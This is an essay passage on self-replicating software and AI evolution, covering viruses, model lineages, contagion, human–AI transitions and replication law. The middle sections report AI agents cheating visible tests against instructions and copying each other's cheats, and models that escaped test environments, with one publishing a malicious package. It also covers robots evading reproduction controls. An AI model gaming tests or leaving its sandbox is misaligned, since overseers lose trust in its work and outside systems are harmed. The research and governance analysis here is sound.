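A computer virus is code that inserts copies of itself into other programs and runs when someone runs one of them. A worm is a separate program that travels from machine to machine over a network. People had written viruses for the Apple II by 1980, but the name dates from 1983, when Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of self-copying code as an experiment for a security seminar. Cohen (1984) reports in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he ran his tests only with the consent of the systems' administrators. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that modifies others to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself".

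The first worms, which researchers at Xerox described in 1982, did useful jobs such as delivering mail and shutting off idle workstations. The Internet Worm of November 1988 did not evolve, but it got out of control and clogged thousands of machines. Its author was Robert Tappan Morris, whose father had written the unbeatable program in the Bell Laboratories game Darwin.

In the following years some scientists asked whether such programs were alive, which is a separate question from whether they evolve. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, checked viruses against nine properties that researchers associated with life. Viruses clearly had some of them, such as a stored description of themselves and growth in numbers. But the computer does the copying, and it would use just as much electricity to run a game. Spafford concluded that viruses are not alive. That August, the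 physicist Stephen Hawking said that they are, as Watts (1994) reported in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*.

### Why authors made most of the changes

Spafford thought that viruses did not evolve. Some changed their own code with every copy, but this altered only how the code looked, not what it did. If a virus picks a new appearance at random each time, its copies also do not inherit any advantage the old one gave. Changes in function came from programmers. Some viruses for the IBM PC had more than a dozen variants, a few of which differed by only two or three instructions.

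In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) came to much the same conclusion about later malware, or malicious software. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as anyone knew, people had engineered all the new viruses. Malware replicates and is subject to selection, but its copies rarely behave differently by accident, because random changes nearly always break ordinary machine code. If one random change in 200 left such a program working, five changes in a row would leave it working about three times in a trillion. If one change in five left a program working in a language designed for digital organisms, five in a row would leave it working about once in 3,000 times. A human programmer can make all five changes at once and test the result.

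Accidents have occasionally produced new viruses. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a copy of the CIH virus that was randomly corrupted in an inessential part. The copy could still reproduce, and most antivirus scanners missed it. They also describe an error in Microsoft Word that created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are small scripts inside documents. Variants that kept the copying command could still spread.

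Other macro viruses lost parts of themselves as they spread. Virus Bulletin (1999) gives the example of a virus with three macros that failed to copy one of them when a user saved a document in a certain way. If the remaining two could still reproduce, researchers called the result a "viable devolved virus". Virus Bulletin's reprint of the article, *Throwback Thursday* (2015), mentions that the Rapi family was famous for having several devolved variants.

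No author planned these variants, and their copies inherited the change, but there is little evidence that they spread because of it. The strongest case is CIH, where the accident hid the new variant from scanners that removed the original. That was still only one step, while the lineage that evolved EQU in Avida took 111 steps.

Antivirus researchers group malware into families, but lines of descent can be hard to establish. Bontchev points out in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* that two macro viruses may share some macros, or one may contain all of the other's. Shared code therefore does not show which virus came first.

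*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) avoids the problem of descent by comparing 25 years of malware to the way plant communities replace one another on a piece of land. Changes in computing, competition among malware and the response of antivirus makers all helped new types displace old ones. The comparison explains why one type gives way to another but not where the new type comes from, because a plant community does not descend from the one it replaces.

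Selection among viruses happened largely without anyone choosing which ones spread. Spafford reported that few new viruses became widespread, and that several hundred of the thousands then known were well established. Individual viruses have hardly evolved on their own, but malware as a whole has, because the variation that evolution needs can be designed. Programmers altered earlier programs, and some versions spread on the open network while others did not.

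### Forty years without a takeover

Boudry has called viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in software that spreads itself. They have had billions of machines to attack but have not taken over the internet. He sees their contest with antivirus makers as a precedent for the arms race he expects with feral AI.

This is good evidence against the idea that anything able to copy itself will eventually overrun the network. Every machine belongs to someone who wants it for another purpose, and a whole industry works to remove unwanted programs. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because the automatic mutations of viruses almost never gave them new functions, even though Boudry describes viruses as "constantly mutating". The evidence therefore mostly shows how far programs spread when people have to write every improvement. In a closed test, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine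 rewrote their own tools and instructions. A language model that did this as it spread would no longer need people to write its improvements.

Software that spreads itself has also been hard to get rid of over the same forty years. Spafford expected existing viruses to keep spreading for many years even if nobody wrote another, because so many machines and archived disks already carried them.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

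AI models shared online change constantly, but unlike viruses, they rely on people to do all the copying. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download a model, modify it and upload the result, often with a tag that names the parent model.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models. The trees include fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save space. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members. Its original model has 18 children, but only two have children of their own. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

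To study inheritance, Laufer and colleagues looked only at fine-tunes, which usually have one parent. They measured how similar two models were in their metadata rather than their weights. The metadata are short standard entries that list such things as a model's task, licence and languages. They repeated the comparison with model cards, the longer documents that describe a model and its uses. Members of a family resembled each other far more than models picked at random.

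Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parents, which random mutation would not produce. Licences, for example, changed in 15% of cases. If children changed licences independently and at random, 85% of them would keep their parent's licence, but two siblings would both keep it only about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations on Hugging Face are fast and directed.

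| Trait | Change from parent to child | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of 320,065 cases | From commercial or restrictive terms to more permissive ones |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases | From basic processing, through generating text or images, to classification |
| Languages | The child usually lists fewer | From many languages to English |
| Model card | About half as long on average | Towards templates and automatic text |

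Some of this resemblance may come from the tools people use. About 30% of derived models have cards marked as automatically generated, and two people who use the same fine-tuning software may upload very similar descriptions of quite different models. A model whose card lists only English may still work in the other languages listed for its parent.

When the licence changes within a lineage, a developer's conditions can disappear while most of what the model learned remains. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the licence too. When it changed, it most often became one of two permissive licences without that requirement.

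Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures in the environment, such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but in the Price equation a consistent difference between parents and children counts as transmission, not selection. To detect selection, researchers would have to compare the number of descendants left by models with different licences.

People favour some models over others. Downloads are one measure of this, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that only 7% of them go to models that have been modified two or more times in succession. So most use stays close to the original models, even though some lineages go deeper. All of this selection is human choice, which makes it a breeder scenario with a very large number of breeders.

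### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents can also come to resemble one another without anyone copying or modifying a model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

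Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could read one another's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted by the automatic check then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison could mislead, because teams with a cheat on record might have been given problems that invited cheating. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed in only one respect. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The 44% starting rate is high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated.

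Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid also planted one cheater in simulated networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters was 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12%.

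These agents passed a method to one another, and in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Some versions also spread better than others. When another agent had written the cheat, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 did when the experimenters had written it. A label applied automatically, without a person deciding case by case, also affected copying.

The experiments demonstrate contagion in a laboratory but not yet evolution, partly because the evidence for inheritance was weak. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid also did not follow competing versions of a cheat long enough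 to see whether one displaced another.

### Personas that users pass on

Ideas last longer if agents write them down. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents passed beliefs and goals to one another through messages and saved them in memory files. The researchers had bred the starting messages by having a language model rewrite them and keeping those that spread best, so the experiment's design included both variation and selection. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning made agents almost immune. The researchers judge the risk real but limited at present.

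Their messages also tended to develop the same themes, such as consciousness and resonance, whatever belief they carried. Similar themes appear in the best-known case outside a laboratory, described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found chatbot characters, which he calls "Spiral Personas", that often talked about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Their users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", records that let a particular character continue elsewhere. When Lopez tried a few seeds, about half worked.

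Here text gets copied, users and models both rewrite it, and the new character partly resembles the old one. People decide what to post, so a seed prompt that makes users want to share it will spread, even though nobody sets out to make prompts more contagious.

It is less clear how much of the resemblance comes from descent. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise that April, mostly among GPT-4o users, shortly after the model was updated. A change in that model could have produced similar characters in many places at once. The recurring themes in the work of Papadopoulos and colleagues also suggest that resemblance can arise without descent, since models seem to arrive at these themes repeatedly. Lopez's search by hand also doesn't show which seed came from which.

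*Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. In Hull's terms, the persona would be the interactor. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the text behind it spread at its users' expense. The essay predicts distinct strains by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to public posting. Finding that personas still all looked alike by then would be evidence against strong selection. Testing this prediction would require a dated collection of seeds with known ancestry.

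### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026 several AI models entered real computer systems belonging to outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents across seven test runs.

None of this was reproduction. Each run involved a single instance of a model, and Anthropic found no coordination with other agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Those installations copied the package, not the model, and Anthropic does not report that the package made further copies of itself. The model published three versions of the package, but there is no sign of a lineage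 in which some outcompeted others.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident. The assessment also leaves out a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Leaving a test environment shows that a model can reach other machines, which it must do to spread, but selection has no offspring to act on unless the model leaves a copy behind.

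The behaviour could still pass to later models through the developer's own work. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic credits changes in training for some of the improvement, but it did not find a single cause of the original fault and is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

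## Whether humans and machines could evolve as one unit

AI models, prompts and agents spread because people share, post and buy them, but people are not members of the populations that evolve this way. Paul Rainey, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has argued since 2023 that people and AI might become parts of a single unit that evolves as a whole. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that machines will evolve separately and push people aside. Both sides speak of a major transition in evolution but mean different things by it.

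### Two old transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995, defining them mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They added that, after a transition, things that could once reproduce alone can do so only as parts of something larger. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes the complaint that their list of eight transitions lacked unity. The last item was the origin of human societies with language, in which no free-living creatures merged into a bigger one. Many biologists now concentrate on transitions that produce a new kind of individual.

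The complex cells of animals and plants arose from such a transition. They descend from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that once lived separately. In an essay for the magazine Max Planck Research, Rainey (2023) writes that the two were loosely associated at first and probably went through a long period of conflict before one ended up inside the other. From then on they reproduced together. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

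Bodies with many cells arose differently, from related cells that stayed together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines how this could begin in a pond where oxygen is plentiful only at the surface. Single bacteria settle on reeds, and each grows into a floating mat around its reed. When a mat becomes too heavy and sinks, cells from a surviving mat colonise the empty reed. Mats therefore have offspring even though no cell has evolved a way to make them reproduce. Over time, cells that grow fast but sink their mat early lose out to slower-growing cells that make more glue. Competition between cells never quite disappears, and in animals it can return as cancer.

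### When a collective can evolve

A collective evolves as a unit if Lewontin's conditions hold for collectives as well as for their members. Beehives meet these conditions, since hives differ, some leave more new hives than others, and new hives resemble those they came from. Rainey thinks human societies do not, because they have no offspring societies that resemble them as new hives resemble old ones. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

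It is hard to explain how collectives first came to reproduce. Selection among them cannot be the cause, since it can start only once they already reproduce. Rainey's solution, which he calls ecological scaffolding, is that their surroundings can make them reproduce at first, as the reeds did by keeping mats apart and leaving gaps for new ones.

He reports an experiment that demonstrates scaffolding. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used each sample to start a new well. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, yellow wells persisted because selection among wells overcame selection for faster-growing cells within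 them.

However, the researchers did all the copying, so the wells never reproduced on their own. Rainey expects the two colours to eventually evolve ways of keeping the mixture steady by themselves, but the support for this comes from mathematical models.

### A child who inherits an assistant

Rainey proposes that a social rule could be the scaffold that lets people and AI evolve as one unit. People already vary, reproduce and pass on traits. AI devices vary too, because they learn from their users, but they have no offspring. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The person and the device would then have descendants together. Rainey sees little difference in principle between this and the early stages of the complex cell's evolution. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

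A hypothetical mother, Mara, has asthma and has used one AI assistant for thirty years. The assistant has learned to warn her when the air is bad, and to be blunt because she ignores polite reminders. When her daughter Lena is born, Mara copies what the assistant has learned to a new device. Lena gets half of Mara's genes but everything the assistant learned. Lena has asthma too, so the warnings help her from the start. Her assistant then learns from her for another thirty years, and her children receive a copy with lessons from both women.

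Selection could act on this inheritance only if mothers with different assistants raised different numbers of children. Suppose half of all mothers have an assistant like Mara's and raise 2.2 children on average, while the others raise 1.8. If assistants pass from mother to child, 55% of the children and 60% of the grandchildren will have Mara's type. If half of the children instead replace their inherited assistant with one picked at random from the parents' generation, only 52.5% of the children will have it. If a company gives every child the same standard assistant, there is no variation for selection to act on.

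People's genes could change as well. If asthma used to reduce the number of children people had, and the warnings remove that effect, then genes that raise the risk of asthma will become more common than they would have been without the warnings, and later generations will need the warnings more. This is one way selection could produce the growing dependence that Rainey predicts, until the partnership no longer needs a law to maintain it.

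Rainey raises the objection that hammers also affect survival and get passed on. He accepts much of the comparison but replies that AI can learn and respond in real time, so humans and AI could adapt to each other much faster. That difference is real, but his argument rests mostly on the inheritance rule, which would apply just as well to a farm that feeds each generation of a family. If a family and its farm are not one individual, a family and its AI assistants need something more than inheritance to become one. Rainey's best candidate is mutual dependence that evolves because the two are inherited together.

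### A partner that people made themselves

In September 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg published a broader version of the idea in PNAS. The paper's opening, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a global AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would reproduce and supply energy, and the AI would be the hub for information. The institute lists early signs of this, such as AI's influence on whom people choose as partners and on their access to education.

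This version is harder to fit to the conditions. A single worldwide system has no offspring and no rivals of its own kind, so there is no population of human–AI wholes for selection to act on. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this and distinguishes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens to the AI | Whether people and AI have joint offspring |
|---|---|---|
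| Lasting infrastructure | Developers keep retraining it, but it does not reproduce | No, though it may affect which people have children |
| Replicating partner | AI lineages copy themselves, vary and form partnerships with people | Possibly, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Inherited component | Children receive AI derived from their parents' | Yes |

Rainey classifies today's large language models as lasting infrastructure and describes them as "persistence without descent". This description fits a commercial chatbot that its maker updates for everyone, but it fits openly shared models less well, since those on Hugging Face have lines of descent.

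In an autogenic transition, in Rainey's terms, a lineage makes something and then absorbs it into its own system of inheritance. The complex cell is an imperfect precedent for a union with AI, because its two partners started out as separate lineages, whereas humans made AI. Tools and language also came from within the human lineage, but Rainey does not think they have produced a new individual. In transmissible cancers, part of an individual became a separate lineage instead. Cells from one animal's tumour, in dogs and in Tasmanian devils, began to spread from animal to animal and have evolved separately ever since.

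His closest precedent for absorption comes from experiments with bacteria. Mutants that exploited a group of cells ended up founding new groups, acting somewhat like eggs or sperm, so a product of a lineage can become part of how that lineage reproduces. But the mutants were living cells that already reproduced, whereas an assistant needs somebody to copy it.

### Slow generations and commercial owners

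Human generations are very long compared with those of software. With the advantage in Mara's example, an assistant that starts in 1% of families would need about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to reach half of them. An AI lineage that copied itself every three days would go through about 3,650 generations in one human generation. In the experiment with coloured bacteria, selection among wells could keep up because it happened every two days, after a few dozen cell divisions at most. Selection among families would have to counter far more change between rounds.

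Rainey's reply to the hammer objection is also his best answer about speed, because an assistant can adapt to its user within days. But this adaptation is learning, which falls under transmission in the Price equation. It could make people dependent on AI within a few years without any selection among human–AI pairs.

Companies also replace devices long before a child grows up. Rainey answers in his magazine essay that the hardware and operating system can change any number of times, provided that what the algorithms have learned is copied to the children. This resolves the problem of changing devices, but only part of the problem of company control. A typical assistant might combine a base model, which the company updates for all its customers at once, with a memory of one family. Only the memory would pass down the family line. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary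 Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) explain that partners that separate and form new associations each generation have no joint lineage, so selection cannot act on the combination as a whole.

The same framework distinguishes how well a body's parts work together from whether it can evolve. A mule's organs depend on one another completely, yet mules are sterile and form no lineage. People who could not find their way, remember appointments or do their jobs without AI would likewise depend on it without forming a new unit of evolution. Rainey agrees that dependence is not enough. He describes a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, he does not count the person and the AI as a full individual unless they reproduce as a pair.

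Businesses might avoid the problem of slow human generations. They vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in a system that someone could copy to a new place, where the copy would recruit new staff. He credits the idea about business structures to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna, whose paper is *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Market competition could then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and people would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the AI's routines.

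This seems more plausible than compulsory inheritance within families, because companies already open branches and nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. But it is a weaker case of union, because each new firm hires its own staff, so by Wilmsen and Kost's test the staff and the AI have no joint lineage. The set of routines evolves, and people are closer to a resource it depends on.

### Machines as the evolving unit

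That outcome is close to what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". The argument is that AI and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert what people need to survive. Such a system need not be more intelligent than people, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, can manipulate mammals.

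"Sooner or later" holds only if nothing else stops the growth first, and computer viruses have met considerable resistance in forty years. Still, the difference in speed makes displacement more plausible than union, and Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

Whether displacement would count as a major transition depends on the definition. It could qualify under the 1995 definition, since evolving software would store and transmit information in a new way. Under the narrower definition, which requires a new individual, machines that replaced people would be more like the grey squirrels. A new individual would arise if, for instance, AI agents came to reproduce only as teams. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that agent teams already make it unclear what counts as a "single" AI, but describes such trends as too ordinary to be evidence of a major transition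 yet.

The same AI assistant could form one evolving unit with its users or displace them, depending on how it spreads. If it can spread only through its users' children, a version that reduces the number of children also reduces its own copies. Suppose instead that a version reduces the number of children by 10%, but one child in five also passes it to an unrelated friend. For every 100 copies an ordinary assistant leaves, this one leaves 90 × 1.2 = 108, so it spreads even as the families that carry it shrink. Most software passes easily between strangers, so shared interests between people and AI would be hard to maintain.

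### Who would control the inherited part

Even a successful union might go badly for people. Rainey points out that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in charge, and that people could end up in the position of mitochondria. Hochberg is less worried, because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But that complexity and stability belong to the whole, which is little comfort to anyone who would become a part of it. The whole would not necessarily be a person either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats becoming a single mind as a further step that would need additional organisation.

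The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes Rainey and Hochberg's aims as cooperative integration and preserving human agency. These aims can conflict, because Rainey's scheme requires children to keep what they inherit, while agency seems to include the right to refuse it, erase it or switch to another system. Each child who does so weakens the inheritance that the union depends on. A parent might also object to handing over thirty years of private conversations.

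Society would have to decide which parent's assistant a child receives. Rainey thinks transmission from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, because competing versions from two parents could harm the child. He asks whether the choice of parent should then depend on sex. If only mothers passed assistants on, selection would do little to correct an assistant that served sons badly, because sons would never pass it on.

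The largest question is who may alter the contents. Rainey doubts they could ever be free of outside influence, and his worst case is a state, party or religious group that makes its followers use AI trained to serve its goals. He thinks AI systems themselves could even conceivably demand a monopoly over their users. A company could have similar power without any such ambition, since one update could change what millions of families pass on. *Instrumental succession* argues that a merger between people and AI has already begun, and that a small number of powerful people and organisations are setting its terms through commercial and technical decisions, often without adequate deliberation.

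## Governing who and what may be copied

If people come to depend on AI systems that others can copy and alter, governments will have a reason to regulate the copying. They have some experience with much simpler programs, which they handled mainly by punishing the people who released them.

### Punishing the author

The Internet Worm of 1988 became the leading case. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment on Robert Tappan Morris's appeal, explains how he had tried to limit the worm's numbers. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if so. An administrator could have blocked such a worm by making a computer always answer "yes", so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He also counted on shutdowns, which killed the worm and typically happened every week or two. But he underestimated how often the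 worm would check the same machine. A machine checked seven times a day would gain one extra copy a day, or about ten between shutdowns, while one checked 700 times a day would gain a hundred a day.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that he had never meant to cause damage. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

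That ruling applies to someone who underestimates a replicator, but liability still depended on access. A law review article, *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?* (1994), pointed out that the Act did not ban writing or spreading harmful code. A virus author might access one computer, and other people might then unknowingly carry the virus on diskettes to machines they were allowed to use. Two bills introduced in Congress in 1989, including the Computer Virus Eradication Act, had failed. Six states had specific provisions. Minnesota banned the distribution of destructive programs, including any program that produced another destructive program. Even that ban did not cover the kits that let people without programming skills make viruses.

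California was one of the six. It made "computer contamination" a crime, as DeGroot (1991) described in *Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws*. The definition in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) includes "self-replicating or self-propagating" instructions designed, for example, to use up a computer's resources. Federal law has also moved beyond access and, in the text published by govinfo, covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation.

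These laws would apply to a criminal who sent out an AI agent to copy itself onto strangers' computers. They fit less well if a model spread without anyone intending it to. Its developer would not have knowingly transmitted it, and a prosecutor could hardly show that the developer had designed it to contaminate other computers. Morris's case would not help much, because he intended the access. Punishment also comes after release, when the copies may already be hard to remove.

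### Replicators designed to stay put

Thomas Ray, the creator of Tierra, planned for containment before any release. He kept his early experiments on an isolated computer with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) put forward a larger project that would run Tierra on volunteers' computers all over the internet, where this kind of isolation would not work.

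Containment would instead come from the language the organisms were written in. The proposal's *Containment* section explains that they could run only on Tierra's virtual computer, which nobody had ever built in hardware. On a real machine they were just data and could not replicate. They could move freely among the volunteers' virtual computers but could not reach the real network. Ray's *Network Tierra FAQ* compares this to the web, where a visitor can read the files a server offers but not the rest of its disk.

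Any volunteer could stop Tierra on their own machine at any time, which would be a local catastrophe for the organisms there. But the section on *Commitment* calls for volunteers to take part for years, and for the reserve to become a permanent part of the net if complex software began to evolve. Individual owners could still leave, but the plan would keep the population as a whole going when it had become most interesting and possibly hardest to predict.

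An AI model's weights are also just data until suitable software loads them. But anyone can get that software free, while Tierra's virtual computer existed only where somebody had installed it. Ray's organisms also could not act outside that virtual computer, whereas an agent is useful because it can send commands to real machines. The models that entered outside companies' systems in 2026 used a connection that was not supposed to exist.

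Nanotechnologists faced a similar problem in theory. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might spread out of control. From 1999 onwards, the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, drew up voluntary guidelines under which artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make them depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines also discourage evolution and recommend error-free copying of the information a replicator passes on, so that any machines that do escape should at least remain unchanged.

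*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposed centralised reproduction facilities for robots. A robot's digital specification can mutate or mix with another's, but a new robot exists only once printers and robot arms have built it. In 2021 no 3D printer could make a complete robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors, so the centre would have to supply ready-made parts. The centre could limit the number of robots built per day, reject a dangerous specification before building anything, test each new robot and shut down reproduction altogether.

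Eiben and colleagues expected evolving robots to find ways round such controls, and suggested a countermeasure for each:

- Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the centre, so people should control the supply of some essential ingredient.
- They might stop sharing data about what they do, so each should carry a recorder like an aircraft's.
- They might lose values that their designers built in, so inspectors should check every new robot for them.

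They had no comparable remedy for people's affection for robots. People might give extra energy to robots with big eyes or charming movements, or be reluctant to switch them off, and these traits would then spread. Some people might even come to see switching off a whole population as killing.

The proposals also address the gap in criminal law when nobody intended the harm. Under them, someone should be able to monitor the evolutionary process and understand it well enough to answer for it. But Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands such processes well enough, and that it is unclear how far designers can be responsible for what appears several generations later.

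A reproduction centre can control robot reproduction because robots need parts. For software, the nearest equivalent to those parts is processors. Governments therefore have some control over models that need data-centre hardware, but very little over any that could run on the processors in ovens and television boxes.

### Red lines and company thresholds

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

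The wording covers what a system can do as well as what it does. By that standard, the systems that copied themselves for Pan and colleagues may already have crossed the line. The researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but they did not help, and nothing in the models required approval. The statement set no penalty for crossing the line.

European law mentions the same risk less directly. The introductory part of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists models making copies of themselves among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 names self-replication as a way people could lose control of a model. Developers that sign the code must assess that risk and hold a model back if they find it unacceptable, but they decide for themselves what level of risk is unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but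 the Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Leading developers gave self-replication a smaller role in their safety frameworks in 2024 and 2025. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint for general autonomy, which called for more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed autonomous replication as a research topic and set no threshold for it.

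The companies had reasons for this. A model that can automate AI research or break into computers is dangerous whether or not it copies itself, and would probably cross another threshold first. But this reasoning holds only if dangerous replicators are very capable. Small models on cheap devices, which worried Anthropic's researchers in October 2026, might spread well without being the best at anything else.

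California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act covers the risk that a model evades its developer's control and causes a catastrophe, but unlike the state's computer virus law, it does not mention self-replication. A replication threshold is therefore enforceable only if a company includes it in its framework.

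| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What must follow | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Nobody named | Governments and developers should prevent it | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious large-scale risk, including loss of control through self-replication | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Assessment and safeguards; no release if the risk is unacceptable | The Act is; the code is voluntary |
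| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Ability to pay for and run copies of itself | The company | A plan for security and safeguards | No; dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Ability to do hours of software work alone | The company | More tests and faster preparation of safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No threshold for replication | The company | Further research | No |
| California's act, 2025 | Very large models and developers | The developer writes the framework; the state can fine it | Publishing and following the framework, reporting serious incidents | Yes |

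None of these rules limits how fast a system may spread or how many copies may exist. They cover assessing a single model's capabilities before release, which is sensible for a developer but doesn't address the population of copies that would have to be controlled afterwards.

### A reproduction number for software

Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania argues in a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics* that software could evolve out of control without general intelligence, and that governance should steer this evolution as well as align the software's goals. He tells three stories about the near future. "Lamarck" is about coding agents that modify themselves, and "Remora" is about companion chatbots that seek resources through their users' attachment to them. In "Mycelium", trading bots operate through companies whose rules are partly computer code, which gives the bots legal standing as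 well as money. A bot that can pay its own hosting bill is harder to remove, because nobody else has to choose to keep it running.

The first of Ulrich's four proposals is to set thresholds for replication, modelled on the number that epidemiologists call R0. This is how many people one infected person infects, on average, in a population where nobody is immune. For software, the equivalent is

R = b × T,

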